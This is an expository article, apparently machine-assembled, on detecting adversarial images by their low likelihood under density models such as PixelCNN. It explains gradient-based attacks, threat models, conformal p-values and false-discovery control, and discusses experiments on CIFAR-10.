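# Detecting adversarial images by their low likelihood under a generative model

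## Adversarial images and the probability of a picture

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person sees no relevant change. The best-known examples are photographs altered to fool image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into categories such as "frog" or "truck". One proposed defence leaves the classifier unchanged and screens the incoming images. The defender trains a second model on clean images, uses it to compute how probable each new image is, and treats improbable images as suspect.

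Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave these inputs their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied, they could turn each sample image into a nearly identical one that the network misclassified. About half of a set of handwritten digits were still classified correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable, but none were after much fainter adversarial changes. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate half of the data. This suggests a cause outside any single network, and one possible cause is that the images are improbable.

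### How attackers build them

An attacker with no limits could replace the frog with a truck, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Usually it limits how much each pixel value can change but not how many pixels can change, which is called an L∞ bound. Other experiments use the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers.

A common setting for small colour photographs is ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale on which computers store colour. Each value can then change by up to about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. With 17 options for each value, the attacker can still choose from up to about 2^12,500 images.

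Most attacks search this space with the help of the classifier's loss, the error measure that its developers minimised in training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the error larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full ε in that direction at once:

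x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. They explain that such a crude step works because many small changes add up. If a model multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and sums the results, the attack can shift the sum by ε · m · n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller FGSM steps and, after each one, clips every value to within ε of the original. In *PixelDefend*, which proposed the density test, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used steps of size 1, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten at ε = 8. Other authors call essentially the same procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), and often start it from a random point within the same limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,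 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 such points and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that flips the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the classifier near the image with a linear approximation, for which a formula gives the nearest point on the border between classes. They step to that point and repeat until the label changes. On small images their changes were about a fifth the size of FGSM's. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats the search as a single optimisation problem:

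minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the size of the change δ. The second falls to zero or below once the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants, and the constant c sets the balance between the two terms. CW takes more computation than FGSM, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the stronger benchmark. Song and colleagues clipped their DeepFool and CW images to the same ε as the other attacks, so ε is only an upper limit on the change these two attacks make.

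All of the methods so far need the classifier's gradients. The boundary attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, such as random pixels, and takes a random walk towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label different. On CIFAR-10, its final changes were slightly smaller than those of DeepFool and CW.

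### What the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker with access to the classifier may or may not know about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three cases. A zero-knowledge adversary attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, while a perfect-knowledge adversary has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both models together. A limited-knowledge adversary knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters, and so has to build a substitute detector and hope that images that fool it also fool the original.

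An unaware attacker ignores the detector, while an aware attacker targets it with full or partial knowledge of it. An unaware attacker may still know every weight of the classifier. Song and colleagues gave their attackers these weights, so their detection experiments are "white-box" with respect to the classifier, but the attacks don't take the density model into account. Carlini and Wagner consider the unaware attacker the weakest threat, which any detector should handle trivially.

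### Giving a picture a probability

A density model is a generative model that assigns every possible image a probability or a probability density. There are 256^3,072 possible images of CIFAR-10 size, nearly all of them static, and their probabilities must add up to one. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters to give the training images as much probability as possible, which leaves less for other images. An image's log-likelihood is the logarithm of its probability or density.

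Nobody could store a table of that length, so the model has to compute each entry from parts. PixelCNN, the model that Song and colleagues used, goes through the image row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of the image is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Researchers call such a model autoregressive. In the version of Song and colleagues, the network outputs 256 probabilities at each position, one for every value that could come next, and the likelihood uses the probability given to the image's actual value. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, so the log-likelihood is the sum of their 3,072 logarithms. In a patch of plain sky, the model can predict the next value closely, so a value eight levels off lowers the total slightly, and thousands of such misses add up.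 Goodfellow and colleagues applied much the same arithmetic to the classifier, and it suggests that a change too faint to see could plausibly change the likelihood a lot.

Normalising flows arrive at an exact density by a different route. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that these numbers follow a simple distribution π, usually a bell curve in each coordinate. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

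log p(x) = log π(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and its determinant measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around the image. The result is a probability density, so it can exceed one, and it depends on the scale of the pixel values. Variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, give only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, at various noise levels. Turning the score into a likelihood takes further computation.

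Log-likelihoods grow with the size of the image, so papers usually quote bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / (height × width × colour channels)

A higher number of bits per dimension means a less likely image. A model that gave all 256 values equal chances everywhere would score 8. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a PixelCNN that scored 3.02 on the CIFAR-10 test images. Multiplying by the 3,072 dimensions of an image gives about 9,280 bits, or a probability of 2^−9,280 for a typical clean picture. The paper's detector flagged anything above 4.68 bits per dimension, which is about 14,380 bits. That rise of 1.66 bits per dimension makes an image about 2^5,100 times less likely, a factor with more than 1,500 digits.

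Factors like this are less impressive than they look, because the likelihoods of clean images also differ enormously. Under the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension, but 175 of the 10,000 were above 4.5, which is more than 4,600 bits above the average for a whole image. A likelihood means little on its own, so the p-value ranks it against the likelihoods of clean images.

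### The low-density hypothesis

Song and colleagues proposed that "adversarial examples largely lie in the low probability regions" of the distribution behind the classifier's training data. They attributed the classifier's errors in those regions to covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it now receives. The classifier sees few or no training images from these regions, so its training doesn't determine how it should classify images there. They compared this to training a network on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and then using it to read house numbers in street photographs. The hypothesis would also explain why one altered image can fool several networks, since classifiers trained on the same dataset lack data in the same regions.

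An early version of this idea appears in the first paper on adversarial examples, where Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. They compared them to the rational numbers, which a random draw from the number line practically never hits although there is one arbitrarily close to every point. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would have such pockets. The rational numbers are also rare only as a set, since a bell curve is just as high at a rational number as right beside it. If adversarial images were like that, they would practically never turn up by chance, yet each one would have an ordinary density, so a test for low likelihood would not detect it.

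Covariate shift also cannot be the whole explanation, as the paper's results for random noise show. At ε = 8, noise puts nearly all test images above 4.5 bits per dimension, but the paper's ResNet, a standard image classifier, still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, against 92% of the clean ones. At the same ε, FGSM cut its accuracy to 15% and BIM to zero. An image can be very improbable and still get the right label, so the direction of the change must matter a great deal.

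Song and colleagues answer that tolerance of noise is a property of particular networks and does not follow from the data. They define a classifier that copies the ResNet's predictions on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and guesses at random above that. They calculate that it would score about 90.6% on clean images and 11% on noisy ones. This shows that good results on clean images do not guarantee good results in low-density regions. It does not explain why real networks tolerate noisy images but fail on adversarial ones, when both are improbable.

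The linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains that point better, because an attack, unlike noise, has a preferred direction. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) list low probability among the possible explanations, along with linearity, memorisation of the training data and reliance on fragile features of the dataset, and call the cause an open research question. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) still found that no existing idea offered a simple explanation that experiments could test.

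A detector can work without knowing why classifiers fail on adversarial images, though, as long as the images lie in regions of low density. They could lie there even if linearity causes the failures. One proposal in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) would fit both linearity and low density. It holds that attacks tend to work along directions in which the data hardly vary, and that a step in such a direction quickly leads away from natural images.

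### Usually, necessarily, recognisably

Researchers can settle whether attacks usually land in low density by running the known attacks and measuring. The word "largely" limits the hypothesis to this claim. Whether attacks must land there is a much harder question, because it concerns every image within the budget, including those that no current attack looks for. The attacker needs only one image, among some 2^12,500 candidates, that has ordinary density and that the classifier gets wrong, and statistics on existing attacks cannot rule out such an image.

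*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) measures how far adversarial images lie from the data manifold, the thin surface that natural images occupy within the space of all possible images. On FONTS, an artificial dataset of letters whose true manifold is known, CW images left the manifold. But the same attack could also produce adversarial examples that stayed on it. Distance from a manifold is not the same as density, so this does not settle the question for PixelCNN or flows, but it is a reason to doubt that adversarial images necessarily have low density, even if they usually do.

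The defender has only a trained approximation of the true distribution of images, so an improbable image may still get a high likelihood from the model. Song and colleagues also note that PixelCNN exposes changes that lower the likelihood much more readily than changes that raise it. An attacker who is unaware of the defense does not exploit this, but one who knows about it and has the density model can follow the gradient of its log-likelihood along with the gradient of the classifier's loss, and search for an image that is misclassified but has a high likelihood under the density model.

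## From a log-likelihood to a p-value

The p-value estimates how often a clean image would have a log-likelihood as low as that of the new input.

### Ranking the input

The defender first computes the log-likelihoods ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_N) of N clean images and stores them. When a new input x arrives, the defender computes ℓ(x) and counts the clean images that are no more likely than x. This count is T:

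T = number of clean images xᵢ with ℓ(xᵢ) ≤ ℓ(x)

p-value = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

The detector flags the input if the p-value is at or below α, the false-positive rate that the defender is willing to accept.

Suppose the defender has 999 clean images, 4 of which are no more likely than the input. The p-value is then (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, so a detector with α = 0.01 flags the input. It also flags every other input with T ≤ 9, which means every input less likely than the clean image with the tenth-lowest likelihood. For a fixed α, the test is therefore a cutoff on the likelihood, which the defender sets using the clean images.

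A huge likelihood ratio can correspond to a modest p-value, because the p-value depends only on an image's rank. Under the PixelCNN of Song and colleagues, an image at 4.5 bits per dimension is about 2^4,600 times less likely than an average clean one. But 175 of their 10,000 test images were even less likely, so its p-value would be 176/10,001, or about 0.018. Rescaling the pixel values doesn't change the p-value, because it shifts a flow's log-density by the same constant for every image and leaves their order unchanged.

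The "+1" in the formula counts the input itself as one of the images in the ranking. Without it, an input less likely than every clean image would get a p-value of zero. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, in tests of this kind, this can happen to an ordinary input. With the correction, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). For 999 clean images this is 0.001, whether the input is slightly less likely than the least likely clean image or consists of pure static. A defender working at α = 0.0001 needs at least 9,999 clean images, because with fewer the detector can never flag anything.

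### Why clean inputs rarely get small p-values

The test guarantees that a clean input gets a p-value at or below α with probability at most α. This guarantee relies on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Images drawn at random without replacement from a fixed collection are also exchangeable, even though they aren't independent, so randomly splitting a dataset is enough.

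The proof only requires counting entries in a list of N + 1 log-likelihoods, one for each of the N clean images and one for the input. The rank of an entry is the number of entries in the list that are no larger than it, including itself. The input's rank is then T + 1, and its p-value is at most α exactly when its rank is at most k, where k is α(N + 1) rounded down.

No more than k entries can have a rank of k or less. To see why, take the largest entry among those that do. All the others are no larger than it, so each of them adds one to its rank, and its rank is at most k. If the input is clean, exchangeability means that each of the N + 1 entries has the same chance of being in this group of at most k. The chance for the input is therefore at most k/(N + 1):

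P(p-value ≤ α) ≤ k / (N + 1) ≤ α

If no two log-likelihoods are equal, the first inequality is an equality. With 999 clean images and α = 0.01, a clean input then has exactly a 1% chance of triggering the alarm. Ties can only raise the ranks, which makes false alarms rarer.

This argument does not require a good density model. A model that assigned arbitrary numbers to images would also raise false alarms on at most 1% of clean inputs, but it would typically catch only about 1% of attacks. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) emphasise this gap between valid error control and useful power in *Beyond Validity*, and note that a rule that never flags anything controls its errors perfectly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the likelihood separates attacks from clean images.

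### The problem with ranking against training images

Song and colleagues used the same formula in 2017, but they ranked each input against the PixelCNN's training images. They justified it with the permutation argument and described the resulting p-values as exact. Their poster repeats the formula, again with training images.

The argument doesn't quite apply, because it needs a function ℓ that treats all N + 1 images alike. Training fits the model to the N training images but not to the new input, so even a clean input will tend to rank too low, and the detector will raise more false alarms than α allows. In the extreme case, a model could memorise its 50,000 training images and give almost no probability to anything else. Every new clean image would then have T = 0 and a p-value of 1/50,001, and the detector would flag it.

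The PixelCNN was far from this extreme. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, as they should be if the ranking is fair, and took this as a sign that the model generalised well. This is good evidence that the error was small overall, but weaker evidence about the small p-values used in detection. If 2% of clean images had p-values at or below 0.01, the false-positive rate at that threshold would be double the nominal rate, and the rest of the histogram would look nearly the same. The check also applies only to one trained model. A defender who trained a larger network, or trained the same one for longer, would need fresh clean images to repeat the check, and could rank against those images instead.

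### Calibration sets and conformal p-values

The standard fix is to set some clean images aside before training and use them only to rank new inputs. Training uses neither these calibration images nor the input, and ℓ is a fixed function once training ends. If the input is clean and comes from the same source as the calibration images, all N + 1 log-likelihoods are exchangeable, and the proof holds without any assumption about overfitting.

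Statisticians call the result a conformal p-value. Conformal methods turn any model's output into a statement with a guaranteed error rate, usually by comparing it with outputs on held-out data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied the version for outlier detection, which uses the formula (T + 1)/(N + 1) and a separate calibration set. *ConfHit* (2026), which applies conformal methods to generative design, similarly requires the ranking function to be trained independently of the calibration data.

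This independence has to cover every choice the defender makes, including which model to use. If a defender trains two PixelCNNs and keeps the one that looks better on the calibration set, the calibration images have influenced ℓ and the guarantee no longer holds. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) gives a practical example of careful separation. Its detector protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses CLIP's internal features instead of a likelihood, but the ranking works the same way. Wan and Yang fix all parts of the detector before setting the threshold on 50,000 normal images, and they compare file hashes to make sure that none of these images appears in the training or test data.

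Holding out a calibration set leaves fewer images for training the density model. Full conformal prediction avoids this by fitting the model to all N + 1 images, including the new input, which restores the symmetry. For a PixelCNN, this would mean training a new network for every new image, so holding out some data is much more practical.

### One fixed calibration set

The 1% in the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have drawn. The defender draws one set and keeps it, so the false-positive rate on future inputs depends on which images are in that set. If the tenth-lowest likelihood in the set is unusually high, the cutoff will be too high for every later input.

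For independent images without ties, the size of this effect has an exact formula. Replace each log-likelihood by the share of all clean images that lie below it. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the density model. With 999 calibration images and α = 0.01, the detector's true false-positive rate is the tenth-smallest of 999 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. In general it is Beta(k, N + 1 − k), with k as in the proof. The mean is 1%, and the standard deviation is

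√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,001) ≈ 0.0031

or about 0.3 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 46% give a rate above the promised 1%. The spread relative to α shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(Nα), so small values of α need many more images. With 9,999 calibration images, the standard deviation at α = 0.01 falls to about 0.1 percentage points.

The same effect makes the number of false alarms vary more than one might expect. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the number of errors in a finite batch follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. For the detector with 999 calibration images and 10,000 clean inputs, this distribution has a mean of 100 false alarms and a standard deviation of about 33, compared with about 10 if the false-positive rate were exactly 1%. A defender who counts 150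 false alarms therefore can't conclude that the inputs have changed.

A defender can guard against an unlucky calibration set by using a stricter cutoff. Wan and Yang use a Neyman-Pearson rule, which sets the cutoff so that the actual false-positive rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. With 999 calibration images, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the rule moves the cutoff from the tenth-lowest calibration image to the sixth-lowest. The detector then flags only inputs with a p-value of 0.006 or less, so it still flags the input with a p-value of 0.005.

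This rule's guarantee holds for one value of α, which the defender has to choose in advance. Bates and colleagues instead adjust all p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, they are valid at every threshold simultaneously. This broader guarantee reduces power further. With 1,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1, one version of their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046. The same formula raises 0.005 to about 0.0101, so a detector with α = 0.01 would not flag that input.

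### Large p-values and harmless changes

A large p-value means only that the input's likelihood is not unusually low. The input may still be adversarial, because the guarantee limits how often clean inputs are flagged but not how often attacks are missed. If an attacker finds a misclassified image of average likelihood, its p-value will be around 0.5.

An image can also be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. The basic test is one-sided and ignores this. Song and colleagues wrote their alternative hypothesis as any difference between the distribution of the input and that of the training images, but their p-value is small only for inputs of low likelihood. A two-sided test looks at both ends. The defender computes the usual p-value, p_low, and a second one, p_high, which counts the clean images that are at least as likely as the input. The combined value is

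two-sided p-value = min(1, 2 × min(p_low, p_high))

The factor of 2 ensures that a clean input has a probability of at most α of getting a combined value at or below α. The combined value is that low only if p_low or p_high is at or below α/2, and for a clean input each of these events has a probability of at most α/2.

With 999 calibration images, an input more likely than all of them has a p_low of 1 and a p_high of 0.001. The one-sided test does not flag it, while its two-sided p-value is 0.002. The two-sided test has less power against unlikely inputs because it doubles p_low. At α = 0.01, it flags them only if T is 4 or less, instead of 9 or less. The two-sided test makes sense because typical images need not be the most likely ones, but the one-sided test is better for attacks that only lower the likelihood.

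Neither version can distinguish an attack from a harmless change. The test rejects the hypothesis that the input comes from the same source as the calibration images, and many harmless changes make that hypothesis false. A new camera with a noisier sensor makes pixel values harder to predict, which lowers the likelihood. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike and easier to predict, so it would probably raise the likelihood and trigger only the two-sided test. Faint random noise, which lowers the likelihood but rarely changes the label, can trigger either test.

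When the defender knows about the change, the simplest remedy is to collect new calibration images, for instance from the new camera. Another is to keep the old images and give more weight to those that resemble the new inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach explain that this weighting restores valid p-values if the mix of clean inputs has shifted and the defender knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become. In practice the defender has to estimate the weights. The method also loses power if a few calibration images with very low likelihood carry much of the weight, because the p-values of attacks then can't get very small.

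### Rare attacks

A p-value is computed on the assumption that the input is clean, so a p-value of 0.005 doesn't mean there is a 0.5% chance that the input is clean. To calculate that chance, the defender also needs to know how common attacks are and how often the detector catches them.

Suppose that 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and that the detector catches 99.7% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are clean:

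| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 99.7 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098.7 |

Only about 1% of the alarms are correct (99.7 of about 10,099). An alarm still raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to about 1%, but a person who checked the flagged images would find about 100 clean ones for every attack. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share, because nearly all the alarms come from clean inputs.

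Lowering the false-positive rate helps much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, which requires at least 9,999 calibration images. With 9,999, the cutoff would be the likelihood of the single least likely image. The true false-positive rate would then vary between calibration sets, following a Beta(1, 9,999) distribution. Its standard deviation is about as large as its mean, and the rate would be more than double the target for about 13% of calibration sets.

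Recent detectors can reach rates of this order on standard images. Wan and Yang report 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images and a detection rate of 99.97% for successful attacks. If 1 input in 10,000 were such an attack, about 27% of the alarms would be correct. The strongest method they compared theirs with had 89 false alarms and a detection rate of 95.56%, so about 10% of its alarms would be correct at the same attack rate. However, the attacks in these experiments were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who adapts to it could lower both the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct.

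### Testing many inputs

A defender who checks 1,000 clean inputs at α = 0.01 should expect about ten false alarms. If the inputs arrive in batches, the defender can instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of clean inputs among those the detector flags. The share counts as zero if it flags none. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values of a batch from smallest to largest and looks for the largest k for which

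k-th smallest p-value ≤ q × k / m

where q is the target rate, for example 10%. It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. The threshold adapts to the batch. With m = 1,000 and q = 0.1, a single flagged input would need a p-value of 0.0001 or less, but if 50 inputs have p-values of at most 0.005, the procedure flags them all.

The p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all come from the same calibration set. If the set happens to contain few low-likelihood images, every input in the batch gets a smaller p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a way that still lets Benjamini-Hochberg keep the false discovery rate at or below q, provided that the clean inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration set.

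Other ways of combining p-values are more affected by the correlation between them. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. The p-values of two clean inputs have a correlation of only 1/(N + 2), but the effect accumulates over a large batch. Bates and colleagues calculate that if a large batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. They also derive a correction.

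Benjamini-Hochberg can be valid and still find nothing, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(N + 1). To flag k inputs, the procedure needs

1 / (N + 1) ≤ q × k / m

Hennhöfer and Preisach work through a case with 1,000 calibration images, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%. The procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. If the batch contains ten attacks and all of them rank below every clean image, the procedure finds all ten. If there are only five attacks, it finds 3.1% of them on average, even when the detector separates them perfectly from the clean images, because it can flag them only if enough clean inputs also rank very low by chance.

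The same condition makes rare attacks hard to detect. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, a batch of 10,000 contains one on average. To flag that input alone at a target of 10%, the procedure needs at least 99,999 calibration images, which is more than CIFAR-10 contains. A larger batch doesn't help, since k and m grow together. The defender can accept a higher share of false alarms, collect more clean images, or narrow down the inputs some other way before testing them.

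The decision on an input also depends on the rest of the batch, so it can change while the input's own p-value stays the same, as Hennhöfer and Preisach show. An attacker could exploit this by filling half of a batch of 1,000 with pictures of static. These pictures would get the smallest possible p-values and raise the threshold for the other inputs to about 0.05, so the detector would flag about 26 of the 500 clean inputs. The false discovery rate would still be within its target of 10%, because the 500 pictures of static count as correct discoveries.

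The false discovery rate is also only an average. A procedure could meet a target of 10% by making no mistakes in nine batches and flagging only clean inputs in the tenth. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) bounds the actual share of false alarms among the flagged inputs instead of its expected value.

Weighting the calibration images to correct for a shift can produce p-values that lack the positive dependence used in the proof for Benjamini-Hochberg. The resulting increase in the false discovery rate seems to be limited. *Almost Controlled* (2026) reports a rate of about 11.1% in a numerical case with 32 inputs and a target of 10%. For a defender who needs a strict guarantee, Hennhöfer and Preisach point to a different selection procedure, designed for weighted p-values, that keeps the rate within its target when the weights are known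 exactly.

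## Experiments with attackers who ignore the detector

The detection rate, unlike the false-positive rate, depends on the likelihoods that the density model assigns to adversarial images. In the simplest experiments that measure it, researchers attack the classifier as if it had no detector and then compute the likelihoods of the images this produces.

### PixelCNN on CIFAR-10

Song and colleagues trained their PixelCNN only on clean CIFAR-10 images, without using the classifier or any attack, so the results do not depend on training on similar attacks. The classifier was a 62-layer ResNet that labelled 92% of the test images correctly. They changed the test images in five ways, all with ε = 8. Four were attacks on the ResNet (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW), and the fifth was random noise, which adds an independent whole number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.

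People can barely see any of the five changes, but each lowered the images' log-likelihoods overall. The p-values of clean test images are almost uniform. Random noise, FGSM and BIM moved the p-values strongly towards zero, which made these images easy to detect. The p-values of DeepFool and CW images also departed clearly from uniform, but were less separated from those of clean images.

The order was the same in the ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. A common summary is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random clean image. The AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. A defender who expects few attacks cares mostly about detection at very low false-positive rates, and Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-positive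 rate of 1%.

Some attacks are easier to detect than others largely because they change the image more. FGSM moves every value by the full 8 levels, while DeepFool and CW look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On a similar ResNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.17, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is less than one level per value. FGSM at ε = 8 has an L2 distance of about 1.74, ten times as much.

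Other kinds of detectors also do worse on small changes. Carlini and Wagner re-tested one by Metzen and colleagues, a small network attached to the inner layers of the classifier and trained on adversarial images. It caught 99% of FGSM images. Against CW images, the best version they could train caught 81% and flagged 28% of clean images.

### Low likelihood and wrong labels

Song and colleagues blamed the classifier's errors on covariate shift, the lack of training images in regions of low density. If that were the main cause, the least likely images should do the most damage. Their own accuracy figures, in per cent, do not fit this. They include VGG, a second classifier with an older design:

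| Change to the images | ResNet, ε = 2 | ResNet, ε = 8 | ResNet, ε = 16 | VGG, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 92 | 92 | 89 |
| Random noise | 92 | 87 | 76 | 88 |
| FGSM | 33 | 15 | 11 | 46 |
| BIM | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepFool | 12 | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| CW | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 8, random noise put 9,874 of the 10,000 test images above 4.5 bits per dimension but lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only five percentage points. CW lowered the likelihood less but reduced accuracy to zero. DeepFool was also harder to detect than FGSM and reduced both classifiers' accuracy more.

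The comparison is slightly biased against the hypothesis, because noise rarely changes a value by the full budget. At ε = 8, its root-mean-square change is 4.9 levels per value, against 8 for FGSM. But doubling the noise to ε = 16, which gives 9.5 levels, still left the ResNet's accuracy at 76%, while CW cut it to 7% with a budget of only 2.

One result fits covariate shift. When Song and colleagues added FGSM images to the ResNet's training data, its accuracy on FGSM images at ε = 8 rose from 15% to 91%, as one would expect if the problem were a lack of examples. But the improvement did not extend to stronger attacks. The same network correctly labelled only 7% of BIM images and none of the CW images.

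An appendix to the paper addresses the noise result by attributing tolerance of noise to inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Its example of a different bias is the hypothetical classifier that guesses at random above 4.5 bits per dimension.

The example is valid, but it weakens the explanation it was meant to defend. Ordinary training would not produce such a classifier, and networks of different designs tolerate noise. If their inductive bias makes noise harmless, it must also make CW changes harmful, since clean training images are scarce in both regions. Covariate shift then explains why the training data permit errors in these regions, but not which images the classifier gets wrong.

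The likelihood measures how unusual the pixels are, which is a poor guide to whether the ResNet's label is wrong. A defender who rejected every image flagged at a cutoff of 4.5 bits per dimension would reject nearly all the noisy images, including thousands that the ResNet would have labelled correctly.

### Why faint noise costs so many bits

Noise is unpredictable, so no density model can give noisy images a high likelihood on average. Adding noise with ε = 8 to an image gives each value 17 equally likely outcomes, apart from values near the ends of the colour scale. The image therefore has 17^3,072 equally likely noisy versions. The probabilities that a model assigns to them cannot add up to more than one, which means that

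average bits per dimension after noise ≥ log₂ 17 ≈ 4.09

The clean test images averaged 3.0 bits per dimension under the PixelCNN. Noise had to raise that average by at least 1.09 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, even under a better model.

The same limit applies to file compression, because a model that gives an image a probability of 2^−n can be used to store it in about n bits. Schnurrer, Seiler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Influence of Clipping in Lossless Predictive and Wavelet Coding*, note that a lossless compressor has to encode all the noise in an image along with its content. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a general formula for the average negative log-likelihood of images from a distribution Q under a model p:

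average of −log p(x) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖p)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable its images are. KL(Q‖p) measures the mismatch between Q and the model and is never negative. Independent noise raises the entropy and so raises the lowest value the average can take.

Density models are also sensitive to faint changes because they use most of their bits to describe faint details. The diffusion model in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) used 1.78 bits per dimension to describe a CIFAR-10 image up to a root-mean-square error of 0.95 levels, and another 1.97 bits per dimension to describe the remaining differences, which people cannot see.

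A model predicts a pixel mostly from the pixels near it. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021) compared a full PixelCNN with a version that could use only pixels up to three rows or columns away. On CIFAR-10, the full model needed 3.12 bits per dimension and the local one 3.25. Information from beyond that small neighbourhood, including most of what identifies the object, saved only about 400 bits per image out of nearly 10,000.

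Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, separated content from texture more directly. A Fourier transform breaks an image into wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. The researchers combined the strengths from one image with the positions from another and computed the mixture's likelihood under Glow, a normalising flow. The mixtures looked much more like the images that supplied the positions. But their likelihoods had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the likelihoods of the images that supplied the strengths, and less than 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the positions.

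A rough calculation shows how the size of a change affects its detectability. Suppose the model predicts each value with a bell curve whose standard deviation is two levels. A clean value then costs about 3.05 bits on average, close to the real figure for CIFAR-10. If the predictions stay the same, moving every value up or down by δ levels in an unpredictable pattern adds about

0.18 × δ² bits per dimension

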